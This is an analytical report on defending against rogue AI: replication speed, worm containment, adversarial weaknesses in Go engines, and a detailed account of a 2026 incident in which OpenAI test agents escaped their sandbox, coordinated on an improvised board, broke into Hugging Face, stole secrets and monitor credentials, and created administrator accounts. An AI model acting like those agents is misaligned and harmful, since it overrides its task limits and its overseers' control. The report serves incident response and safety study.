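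These rates are shares of the existing copies, but a human team removes a roughly fixed number of copies an hour. Suppose a team can find and delete ten an hour. If copies double every 6 hours, the team can keep up with at most about 87 copies, and a single copy would become 87 in about 39 hours. If they double every 24 hours, the team can keep up with about 346, and a single copy would take more than eight days to reach that number. Once there are more copies than the team can keep up with, it falls further behind every hour unless it gets more people or automates the work.

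*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, made a similar calculation for an ordinary worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. It simulated defences against Code-Red, which had infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours in July 2001. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second, so it found a new victim about every 20 minutes. When the simulated defenders blocked infected machines one at a time, they had to detect the worm, warn every defender and switch on the countermeasure in less than 20 minutes to contain it. The table's last column uses the same threshold for a much faster opponent.

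If the defenders instead used filters that recognised the worm's code, they had two hours, because a single warning was enough to block every copy. Moore and colleagues noted that this advantage disappears if the worm keeps changing its form. An AI that devises a new attack for each target could do that, leaving defenders with the slower method of finding machines one at a time.

Acting quickly did not make up for gaps in coverage. Filtering by the 100 best-connected internet providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. Even then, a worm ten times as aggressive as Code-Red could infect 18% of vulnerable machines, however fast the defenders reacted. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to be automatic and cover nearly all paths. Code-Red had shown that human administrators could not routinely intervene within 24 hours.

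### Estimates of how fast an AI could copy itself

Code-Red was a small program that could run on any vulnerable web server, whereas a capable AI model needs expensive chips and a lot of storage. In 2024, when METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, whether such a model could spread at all was still mostly a matter of forecasting. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

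Estimates have changed quickly since then. In August 2025 *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks about 2 hours and 17 minutes long, and that replication was thought to require handling tasks that last weeks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies use before renting out computers.

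In May, Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, showed that an AI could avoid those checks by breaking into a server instead of renting one. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download. The model found a weakness in a second machine, took control of it, copied its weights and software onto it, and started the copy, which then attacked the next machine. The chain made three copies on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

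METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, agents at all four companies METR studied had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, meaning AI running inside the company without the company's permission. Those deployments would at least run on hardware the company owned and could switch off.

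Palisade's results also allow a rough estimate of doubling time. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In tests against a single target, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third succeeded, the number of copies would double about every 2.4 hours. A larger model that had to start the next attack itself succeeded 6% of the time, which would give a doubling time of about 12 hours. The illustrative doubling times of 6 and 24 hours correspond to success rates of about 12% and 3%.

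Real growth would probably be slower, because the researchers made the break-ins easy. They gave the agent its target's address, and each target had one simple weakness, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that are reachable and vulnerable and have suitable graphics chips (GPUs). Few internet servers have such chips, although the number is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

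A model's size also affects how fast it can spread. The larger model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, so sending them takes roughly 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours over one a tenth as fast. Renting hardware to run one copy of the smaller model costs $1 to $2 an hour, so running a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. A system that steals computing power pays nothing, but the owners may notice that their most expensive machines are busy. The most capable models may need specialised equipment, so the most dangerous systems could also be the slowest to spread, unless they found a way to do their work with a smaller model.

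Exponential growth can't last long under these constraints. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become about a thousand in that time. If it doubled every six hours, one copy would become about a trillion, far more than the world's suitable chips could run, so a shortage of chips would stop the growth long before the tenth day.

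In another large test, the number of machines infected by an AI-driven worm grew roughly linearly from the start, rather than exponentially, and growth slowed as the worm ran into harder targets. In each of 15 runs, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Each target required hundreds of calls to the language model, which made the worm much slower than one that replays a fixed attack.

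When growth is linear, doubling the delay only doubles the number of infected machines. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an attack that spreads between the memories of AI agents. As uninfected agents ran out, each infected agent went on to infect fewer than one other on average. But both tests used small, closed populations. On the internet, an AI system would have many more targets and might spread exponentially for longer. Guan and colleagues also expect defenders to have less time as models and chips become more efficient.

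Cleaning a machine without fixing its vulnerability may achieve little, because surviving copies of the AI can break in again. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses a model from the study of diseases to describe this kind of reinfection. If the infection rate is β and the removal rate is γ, the infected share of the vulnerable population settles at 1 − γ/β. If a team removes infections half as fast as they spread, the infected share will therefore stay at half. A rogue AI could make removal harder by splitting into dozens of groups that shared no accounts or machines, so that finding one group would not reveal the others.

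### Limits that apply to a superintelligence

Scarce chips and slow connections would hold back any system, however intelligent. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their 2025 research at RAND, extend this argument to a superintelligence. They hypothesise that people could build safeguards on limits that no amount of intelligence removes:

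- Some computing problems would take so many steps that no feasible machine could finish them.
- A system can't extract information from data that doesn't contain it.
- Moving matter and energy takes time and equipment.

In their main example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan's assumed powers grow, up to the invention of new physics, Alice and Bob add protections. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals, and switch to codes meant to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the intercepted text could equally well stand for any message of the same length, so greater intelligence would not help AIvan read it.

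The secrecy of a one-time pad has been mathematically proved, but the codes that protect most internet traffic depend on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. Even the proof for one-time pads doesn't guarantee that people will produce and use the keys correctly. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* mentions that one-time pads failed unexpectedly during the Second World War. In the best-known case, Soviet officials printed some key pages twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of the messages.

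If AIvan can't break the code, it could try to persuade or deceive someone who has the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect this to be riskier, because people don't reliably do what a manipulator wants and may report the attempt. Defenders can increase the risk by requiring several people to approve an action or by dividing a secret among them. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions were independent, it would have a one-in-1,000 chance of persuading all three. The real chance could be higher, since three colleagues who trust the same forged message from their director are not deciding independently. An AI could also try a thousand such groups, although each failure might alert someone.

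One argument against this optimism is that such safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a memory stick. Shielding doesn't stop an employee from walking out with the data, and a system that can send out only a little information may still send enough to do harm. If ordinary spies and saboteurs can get past these measures, defenders can't assume the measures will stop something much smarter.

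These failures don't refute Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who do not claim that any defence is perfect. They want safeguards to make an attacker use more time, computing power or energy, and to make detection more likely. In the delay calculation, that would lower the rate of harm and shorten the time to detection. It is a reasonable goal when protecting something small and well defined, such as the key that authorises a weapon or the command that shuts down a data centre.

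An attacker needs only one way through, as Byrnes points out, so it is much harder to protect everything an AI could use as a weapon. Even chemical plants and internet-connected cars would need safeguards, and many belong to organisations that don't expect an attack by an AI. An AI might not need to defeat most of these protections, because it could kill one person in a hundred and threaten to continue unless the rest gave in. A system that invented a new kind of weapon would also bypass safeguards designed for the old ones. Physical limits would still apply to it, but defenders would not know which ones to rely on.

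Time is another problem, because engineers have to test safeguards repeatedly and improve them as attackers get better. They would have little time to do this if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months. The effort would still be worthwhile, since safeguards on important targets protect against any hostile AI, whoever built it and whether or not its owner controls it. Physical limits give good reason to expect that defenders could slow down even a very capable system, but the delay might not be long enough.

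### What people can do and what machines must do

In CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*, Scott Orton, the chief executive of a security company, argues that people should leave the moment-to-moment fight to machines and keep strategic oversight. He imagines an AI that manipulates the valves and pumps of a city's water supply in milliseconds, while a human team might need hours to notice a pattern. His company has a commercial interest in the argument, but he is right that nobody could approve each countermeasure to an attack that fast. Calculations of how fast an AI could copy itself leave people more time. If the average copy takes 8.7 hours to make another, a prepared team could investigate the first few and remove them by hand.

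Automatic monitoring has to do most of the detecting, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. People can often verify an alert themselves if the suspect system stays paused while they look. Whether pausing first is justified depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If a company ran 10,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would pause ten harmless agents daily. Those pauses would be a nuisance for a laboratory, but unacceptable if each one cut a hospital off from its network.

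Developers can therefore decide in advance to take steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as stopping a test or isolating a server after a serious alert. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when the staff on call don't answer. Circuit breakers apply the same idea to other systems.

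Requiring several approvals protects against persuasion but slows the decision. One way to reduce this trade-off is to let any one responder stop a system but require several people to agree before it restarts. An AI that fooled one person could then cause an unnecessary shutdown, but could not get itself restarted.

People should keep control of decisions that could do great harm if wrong, such as cutting off a region's internet or electricity. They would need to settle beforehand who may give the order and on what evidence, because if the number of copies doubles every six hours, one copy becomes 16 in a day. Machines should do the repetitive work of blocking and deleting copies, within limits people set. Someone on site will have to disconnect equipment by hand if it has no remote switch or if the rogue AI may control the switch.

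## Contests between people and stronger AI systems

If a rogue AI outmatches its human opponents in skill as well as speed, Yudkowsky and Soares's chess analogy implies that people would lose. But people sometimes beat programs that play far better than they do, either by exploiting a weakness in the program or by starting with a large advantage, and a defender might hope to do the same.

### A weakness in the best Go programs

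In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs overtook the best human players in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary repeatedly played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats, and used that copy to predict KataGo's replies.

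Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the repaired version, and it learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured.

This adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, though amateurs could beat the adversary.

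One of the researchers, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned its strategy. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer suggested an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. To judge whether a group is safe, KataGo has to estimate how many empty points the group touches. The developer thought it probably did this by passing information from stone to stone, a shortcut that would work in more than 99.9% of positions. In a ring, the information could presumably travel around it and be counted twice, making a nearly surrounded group look safe. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often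 until one move before it lost the ring.

A very capable system can therefore have a weakness that a person can exploit, but people did not find this one unaided. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Finding it required an automated search against a copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A company whose own model had escaped would have such a copy, but defenders facing an unknown model might not. An attacker could also use the same method to find weaknesses in a defensive AI. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that many other kinds of AI, including language systems, are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them.

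### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with threatened rings as the starting point for a small share of its practice games. By May 2023 a new version of KataGo won all 50 games against the original adversary, even when it examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version of KataGo when that version examined about 4,000 positions a move. The adversary still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

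Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries.

- More practice with rings was not enough. KataGo's strongest version from May 2024 lost 56% of its games at about 65,000 positions a move.
- They put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned a new attack. The final version still lost 42% of its games to the last adversary at the same search depth.
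- They built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It lost 78% of its games, which suggests that the blind spot did not come from KataGo's type of network.

The defences did make attacks require more computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined about 4,000. Defending against any fixed trick took little computing power. The programs kept failing because the next adversary found a variation that would have given a human player no more trouble than the original.

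In 2026 KataGo's developers moved to their own transformer network. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. This was not a test against a trained adversary, and the newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked was two years older, so it is unclear whether the current version has the weakness.

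Defenders who found a similar flaw in a rogue AI might have to use it quickly and against every copy. If some copies survived and learned from the attack, it might not work again.

### Beating a better player with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, apparently by playing ordinary good Go. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with that advantage, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones.

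Shin lost the first game, in which he did not expect KataGo's second move. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that the move was perhaps a one-point mistake but "made all of my preparation over the past month useless". In the second game he steered play into a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo fewer ways to complicate the game. He won by 4.5 points, then won the third game by 11.5. Afterwards he said he still couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones.

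A defender could copy the approach of the second game by cutting off an AI's options early, before anyone understands its plan. Disconnecting a network is a crude way to do this.

Chess has produced far more data. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, runs programs that play without one or more pieces. Some use networks trained for this, so they are good at setting problems for a human who is ahead. The table shows how strong players have done against them, counting a draw as half a point. Blitz games allow roughly three minutes a player, plus a second or two for each move, and bullet games allow even less.

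| Human's head start | Speed | Human players | Human share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Slow | 17 players, most of them club or master level | 29% |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 25% |
| Rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 32% |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 13% |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | 59% |
| Queen | Bullet | Hikaru Nakamura | 50% |

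The slow games and the top-50 results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, expected the extra rook to help him more than it did. Xiong's result was exceptional. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to finish ahead of the program after it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Xiong succeeded.

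Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs, estimates that a slow game would be fair if a player rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster, had an extra knight, or if one rated about 2400, an international master, had an extra rook. Having a rook instead of a knight therefore makes up for a gap of about 200 points, at which the higher-rated player should score about 76%.

More time to think made a bigger difference. Starting without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games, a drop of nearly 600 points. The comparison is imperfect because the human players were much weaker in the slow games, and Leela tends to get better results against stronger opponents. Against the titled players alone it performed at 2417, still a drop of about 500. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) also concluded that strong players need longer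 games to stay competitive. In a match it describes, grandmaster Awonder Liang, with an extra knight, lost six of ten blitz games at three minutes a player but none of the other four.

Leela kept playing at blitz speed in the slow tournament, so only the humans had extra time. A rogue AI would also use the extra time unless responders had paused it. This is a good reason to pause a system before trying to understand it, even when each hour it keeps running would do little direct harm.

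Players with a large advantage also had little room for error. Every player who won with an extra rook scored at least 97% for accuracy on a standard analysis program, while some who scored more than 90% lost. Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. A defender with more computers, more money and the law on their side could also lose by overlooking something in a complicated situation.

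The handicap needed for an even game can also grow as the engine improves. Leela's results when playing without a knight improved greatly after the project trained a network specifically for those games, and Kaufman expects further rapid progress. An advantage big enough to contain this year's AI systems may be too small for next year's.

### Computer security professionals against AI agents

Security work is closer than games to what a defender would do, though games have clearer winners. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals and several AI agents to find weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission so the owner can fix the flaws. Each professional agreed to work for at least ten hours, and the researchers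 scored findings by difficulty and severity.

The best agent was a version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, which directs a group of AI models from several companies. It scored 95, behind one professional with 111 and ahead of the next with 90. It could investigate several machines at once, while one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the humans gave up on because their web browsers would not open its login page. But it raised more false alarms than the professionals did, and it missed a serious flaw that 80% of them found, because exploiting it required clicking through a graphical interface.

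The study's headline figure of $18 an hour is for a cheaper version of ARTEMIS, which beat only half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a human tester. Together, the ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses, most of which only one or two of them noticed, while ARTEMIS's best version found nine. More copies would probably have found more, but copies of the same agent are likely to miss many of the same weaknesses.

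These scores are out of date because the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that broke into the Zero Energy network, would presumably do much better than ARTEMIS. However, the Zero Energy test did not compare the model with human professionals.

Lin and colleagues also measured attack rather than defence. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Finding weaknesses before an attacker does is useful to defenders, but removing an intruder who is trying to stay is a different task.

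*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) comes closer to testing defence. One AI agent attacked software while another repaired it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. Similarly, fixing one attack on KataGo did not prevent the next.

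The same agents carried on from one round to the next, so the result is weaker evidence than 117 independent trials would be. The attacker could also read each repair, which is realistic for open-source software but less so for a company's private code. Human programmers might have done better than the AI defender. Even so, anyone trying to stop a rogue AI by fixing the flaws it uses should expect to fix many of them, and may do better to take the software offline.

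### People working with AI

Pelrine's games are some of the best evidence that a person and an AI can achieve more together than either could alone. Nobody is known to have used the ring trick before the automated search found it. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. Pelrine understood the trick well enough to beat Leela Zero too, and other people later used it against several more programs.

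People can also learn from AI in advance. The Go professional Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of training with AI, human players would have struggled against KataGo even with three extra stones.

Lin and colleagues did not test teams of people and AI working together, and they excluded AI tools designed to assist a person. But they gave the cheaper version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that humans had found and it had missed. With the right hint, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising where to look, which a human partner could help with. However, the hints came from people who knew the answers, and a real partner would sometimes send the agent to the wrong place. Among the professionals, the strongest checked the output of their automated scanners by hand, while weaker ones relied on it too much.

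Adding a person to an AI system does not always help. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. It tended to improve on people alone when they were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, perhaps because people overruled it at the wrong times. Most of the experiments used everyday tasks without an opponent, such as spotting fake reviews. The results still suggest that a response team should give people the parts of the job they do best, rather than have someone check every move by a faster and more accurate system.

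### From games to a real defence

A real defender might get only one attempt. Shin would have lost a one-game match, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day against Leela. Both improved by playing the same opponent again. The search that beat KataGo depended even more on repetition. It also depended on an opponent that never changed, whereas a rogue AI might notice that a trick was working and adapt.

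The rules of Go restrict both sides. KataGo could only place stones or pass, whereas a rogue AI could copy itself, bribe someone or attack the defenders' computers. But Shin wasn't allowed to unplug KataGo, and a defender who owns the hardware can unplug a rogue AI. As long as the AI runs only on machines the defender can reach, this is a bigger advantage than any number of extra stones. After the AI has spread to other people's machines, the outcome depends more on skill.

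Defenders may not need to win outright. Players in the queen-for-knight contest found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually let the position repeat when it was far behind. The equivalent of a draw might be an AI that survives somewhere but can do no harm. But a draw ends a chess game, while people would have to keep the AI contained for as long as copies of it existed.

It is also hard to know beforehand how much advantage people need to beat a stronger system. Go experts had a decade of games against superhuman programs to learn from, but their estimates of a fair handicap for Shin still ranged from two to six stones. Nobody has comparable experience of fighting a rogue AI. Developers could let responders practise by trying to stop copies of the developers' own models on an isolated network, although a model that recognised the exercise might not use all its abilities.

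## Real incidents in 2026 and how people responded

The closest anyone has come to fighting a rogue AI was in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each one has to hack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. They reached the internet through flaws in a service on OpenAI's internal network, then looked for a way to cheat. Nobody had told them to attack another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

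The agents were rogue in the broad sense, because they acted outside human control. People at the two companies took a long time to notice the agents but then stopped them within days, so the incident was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found that agents had been getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a network-scanning alert to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using a shared software service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

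The evening before that alert, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had made themselves administrators of the service and created two administrator accounts. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the service. They took it offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. OpenAI told the service's maker about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

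The responders had blocked the routes they knew about, and the agents found another, much as each new adversary found a way around the repairs to KataGo. The rebuild also erased the message board, but the agents had a new one by that afternoon.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or how much it mattered. Yet one team had seen agents using it in May, and on-call staff had identified it in June. For almost six weeks, people at the company had known enough to justify keeping the tests closed. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should" have.

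### Detection at Hugging Face

The agents extracted their first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July and ran their first commands there that afternoon. Hugging Face noticed them well before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise. The system connected several signals that together pointed to a break-in.

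Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. The last recovered action in the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), was at 14:14 UTC that day, about 46 hours after the first command. By then the agents had copied private source code and collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and messaging system.

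Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not reliably happen that weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Agents work at the same pace all week, so a defender who is fully staffed only on weekdays gives them a two-day head start.

Part of the attack had ended by itself. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July. It could not find out why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, more than a day before the company shut the agents out. If those agents had kept running, they might have compromised much more of the company's data before it shut them out.

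### The forensic team and the models that refused

After expelling an intruder, responders have to work out what it touched, since any stolen password they miss could let it back in. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through, far more than a human attacker usually leaves. The company gave the logs to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the exposed credentials and separated real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

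Hugging Face's team first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The analysis meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on the company's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

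The filters worked as their developers intended, and Hugging Face did not argue for removing them. It advised other organisations to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to have it ready before an emergency. As a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face had the hardware to run one at short notice, but a hospital or a water company probably would not. AI companies could help by approving known response teams in advance, so that the filters let their requests through.

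In this case, freely downloadable models helped the victim, although such models also let criminals avoid supervision. A government that restricted them to make rogue AI less likely would also need to make sure that defenders had an alternative.

### The link between the two companies

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The company could tell that a system of AI agents had carried it out, but not which model the agents used or who was running them. It had reported the attack to the police and hired outside investigators. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

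OpenAI discovered its own part because the agents had also been attacking OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts on the internal network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. The agents made some of their most serious gains inside OpenAI during that time:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
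|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve an assigned hacking challenge |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials is probably the most worrying entry for a defender. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the credentials to stop the tool from detecting their activity, but an agent that wanted to stay hidden might have tried.

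Early on 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker within a day of comparing it. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

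Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible had stopped, and the company had locked away the family's weights. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

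It therefore took ten days from the alert to find and stop every known version, although they were all on machines that OpenAI controlled. The difficulty seems to have been keeping track of which versions existed and where they were running; the models were not hiding. A company that wants to be able to shut a model down quickly needs an up-to-date list of its copies before an emergency begins.

Removing what the agents left behind was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different model, which had played no part in the first attack, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used these to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. In the terms used for rogue AI, stopping the earlier agents had contained them but had not neutralised the keys and code.

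Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused one kind of training for models it planned to release and moved staff to security and safety. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. This is some evidence that a company may be willing to interrupt valuable work to deal with a dangerous model, although the incident was widely known by then.

### Why OpenAI was slow

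OpenAI already had AI monitors that could probably have caught the agents. They read its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The monitors covered much of OpenAI's training and most of its internal programming agents, but they were not running on the tests in which the attack began.

Some agents objected to the attack in their reasoning. One wrote that what it saw on the message board was "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others recognised that they were probably going beyond their task but carried on. Either kind of remark would have helped a person who saw it in time.

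When people did see warning signs, they did not always know what to do about them. The signs reached different teams at different times, and agents attacking a network during a hacking test did not clearly look like either a security incident or a safety incident. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Presumably, not everyone was sure in June who had the authority to stop or restart a run.

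Responders also lacked a quick way to stop everything at once. OpenAI is building one that would let them halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitors may take 30 minutes to notify staff of a severe alert. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment.

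Under the new rule, a run stops after an alert unless somebody can show that the alert was a mistake. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, responders would have paused the agents by about 13:03, even allowing the full half hour for notification, well before the agents read the secrets or took over the machine.

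It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June, because the staff on call had a correct explanation for what was happening and thought it was harmless. A responder who reasoned the same way today might call the alert a false positive because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. The rule helps staff who are uncertain, but it can't do much about those who are confident and wrong. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that staff must always escalate, which includes attempts to get around a boundary, addresses that problem better.

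OpenAI is building a system that ends tests when nobody answers a page, a step towards its eventual goal of fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Anthropic already does something similar. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's classifier, which detects agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. When it finds an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

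Anthropic's order of events seems better for tests, since a false alarm interrupts only one task. But an automatic stop depends on the classifier recognising the behaviour. OpenAI's rule has the same weakness, because the 30 minutes don't start until a monitor raises an alert.

### Whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked password and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

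But OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already investigated, and it had used its findings to make them better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well they would catch something new.

The independent review provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about how OpenAI's staff responded. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had thought and done, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI limited their work to what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned changes. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

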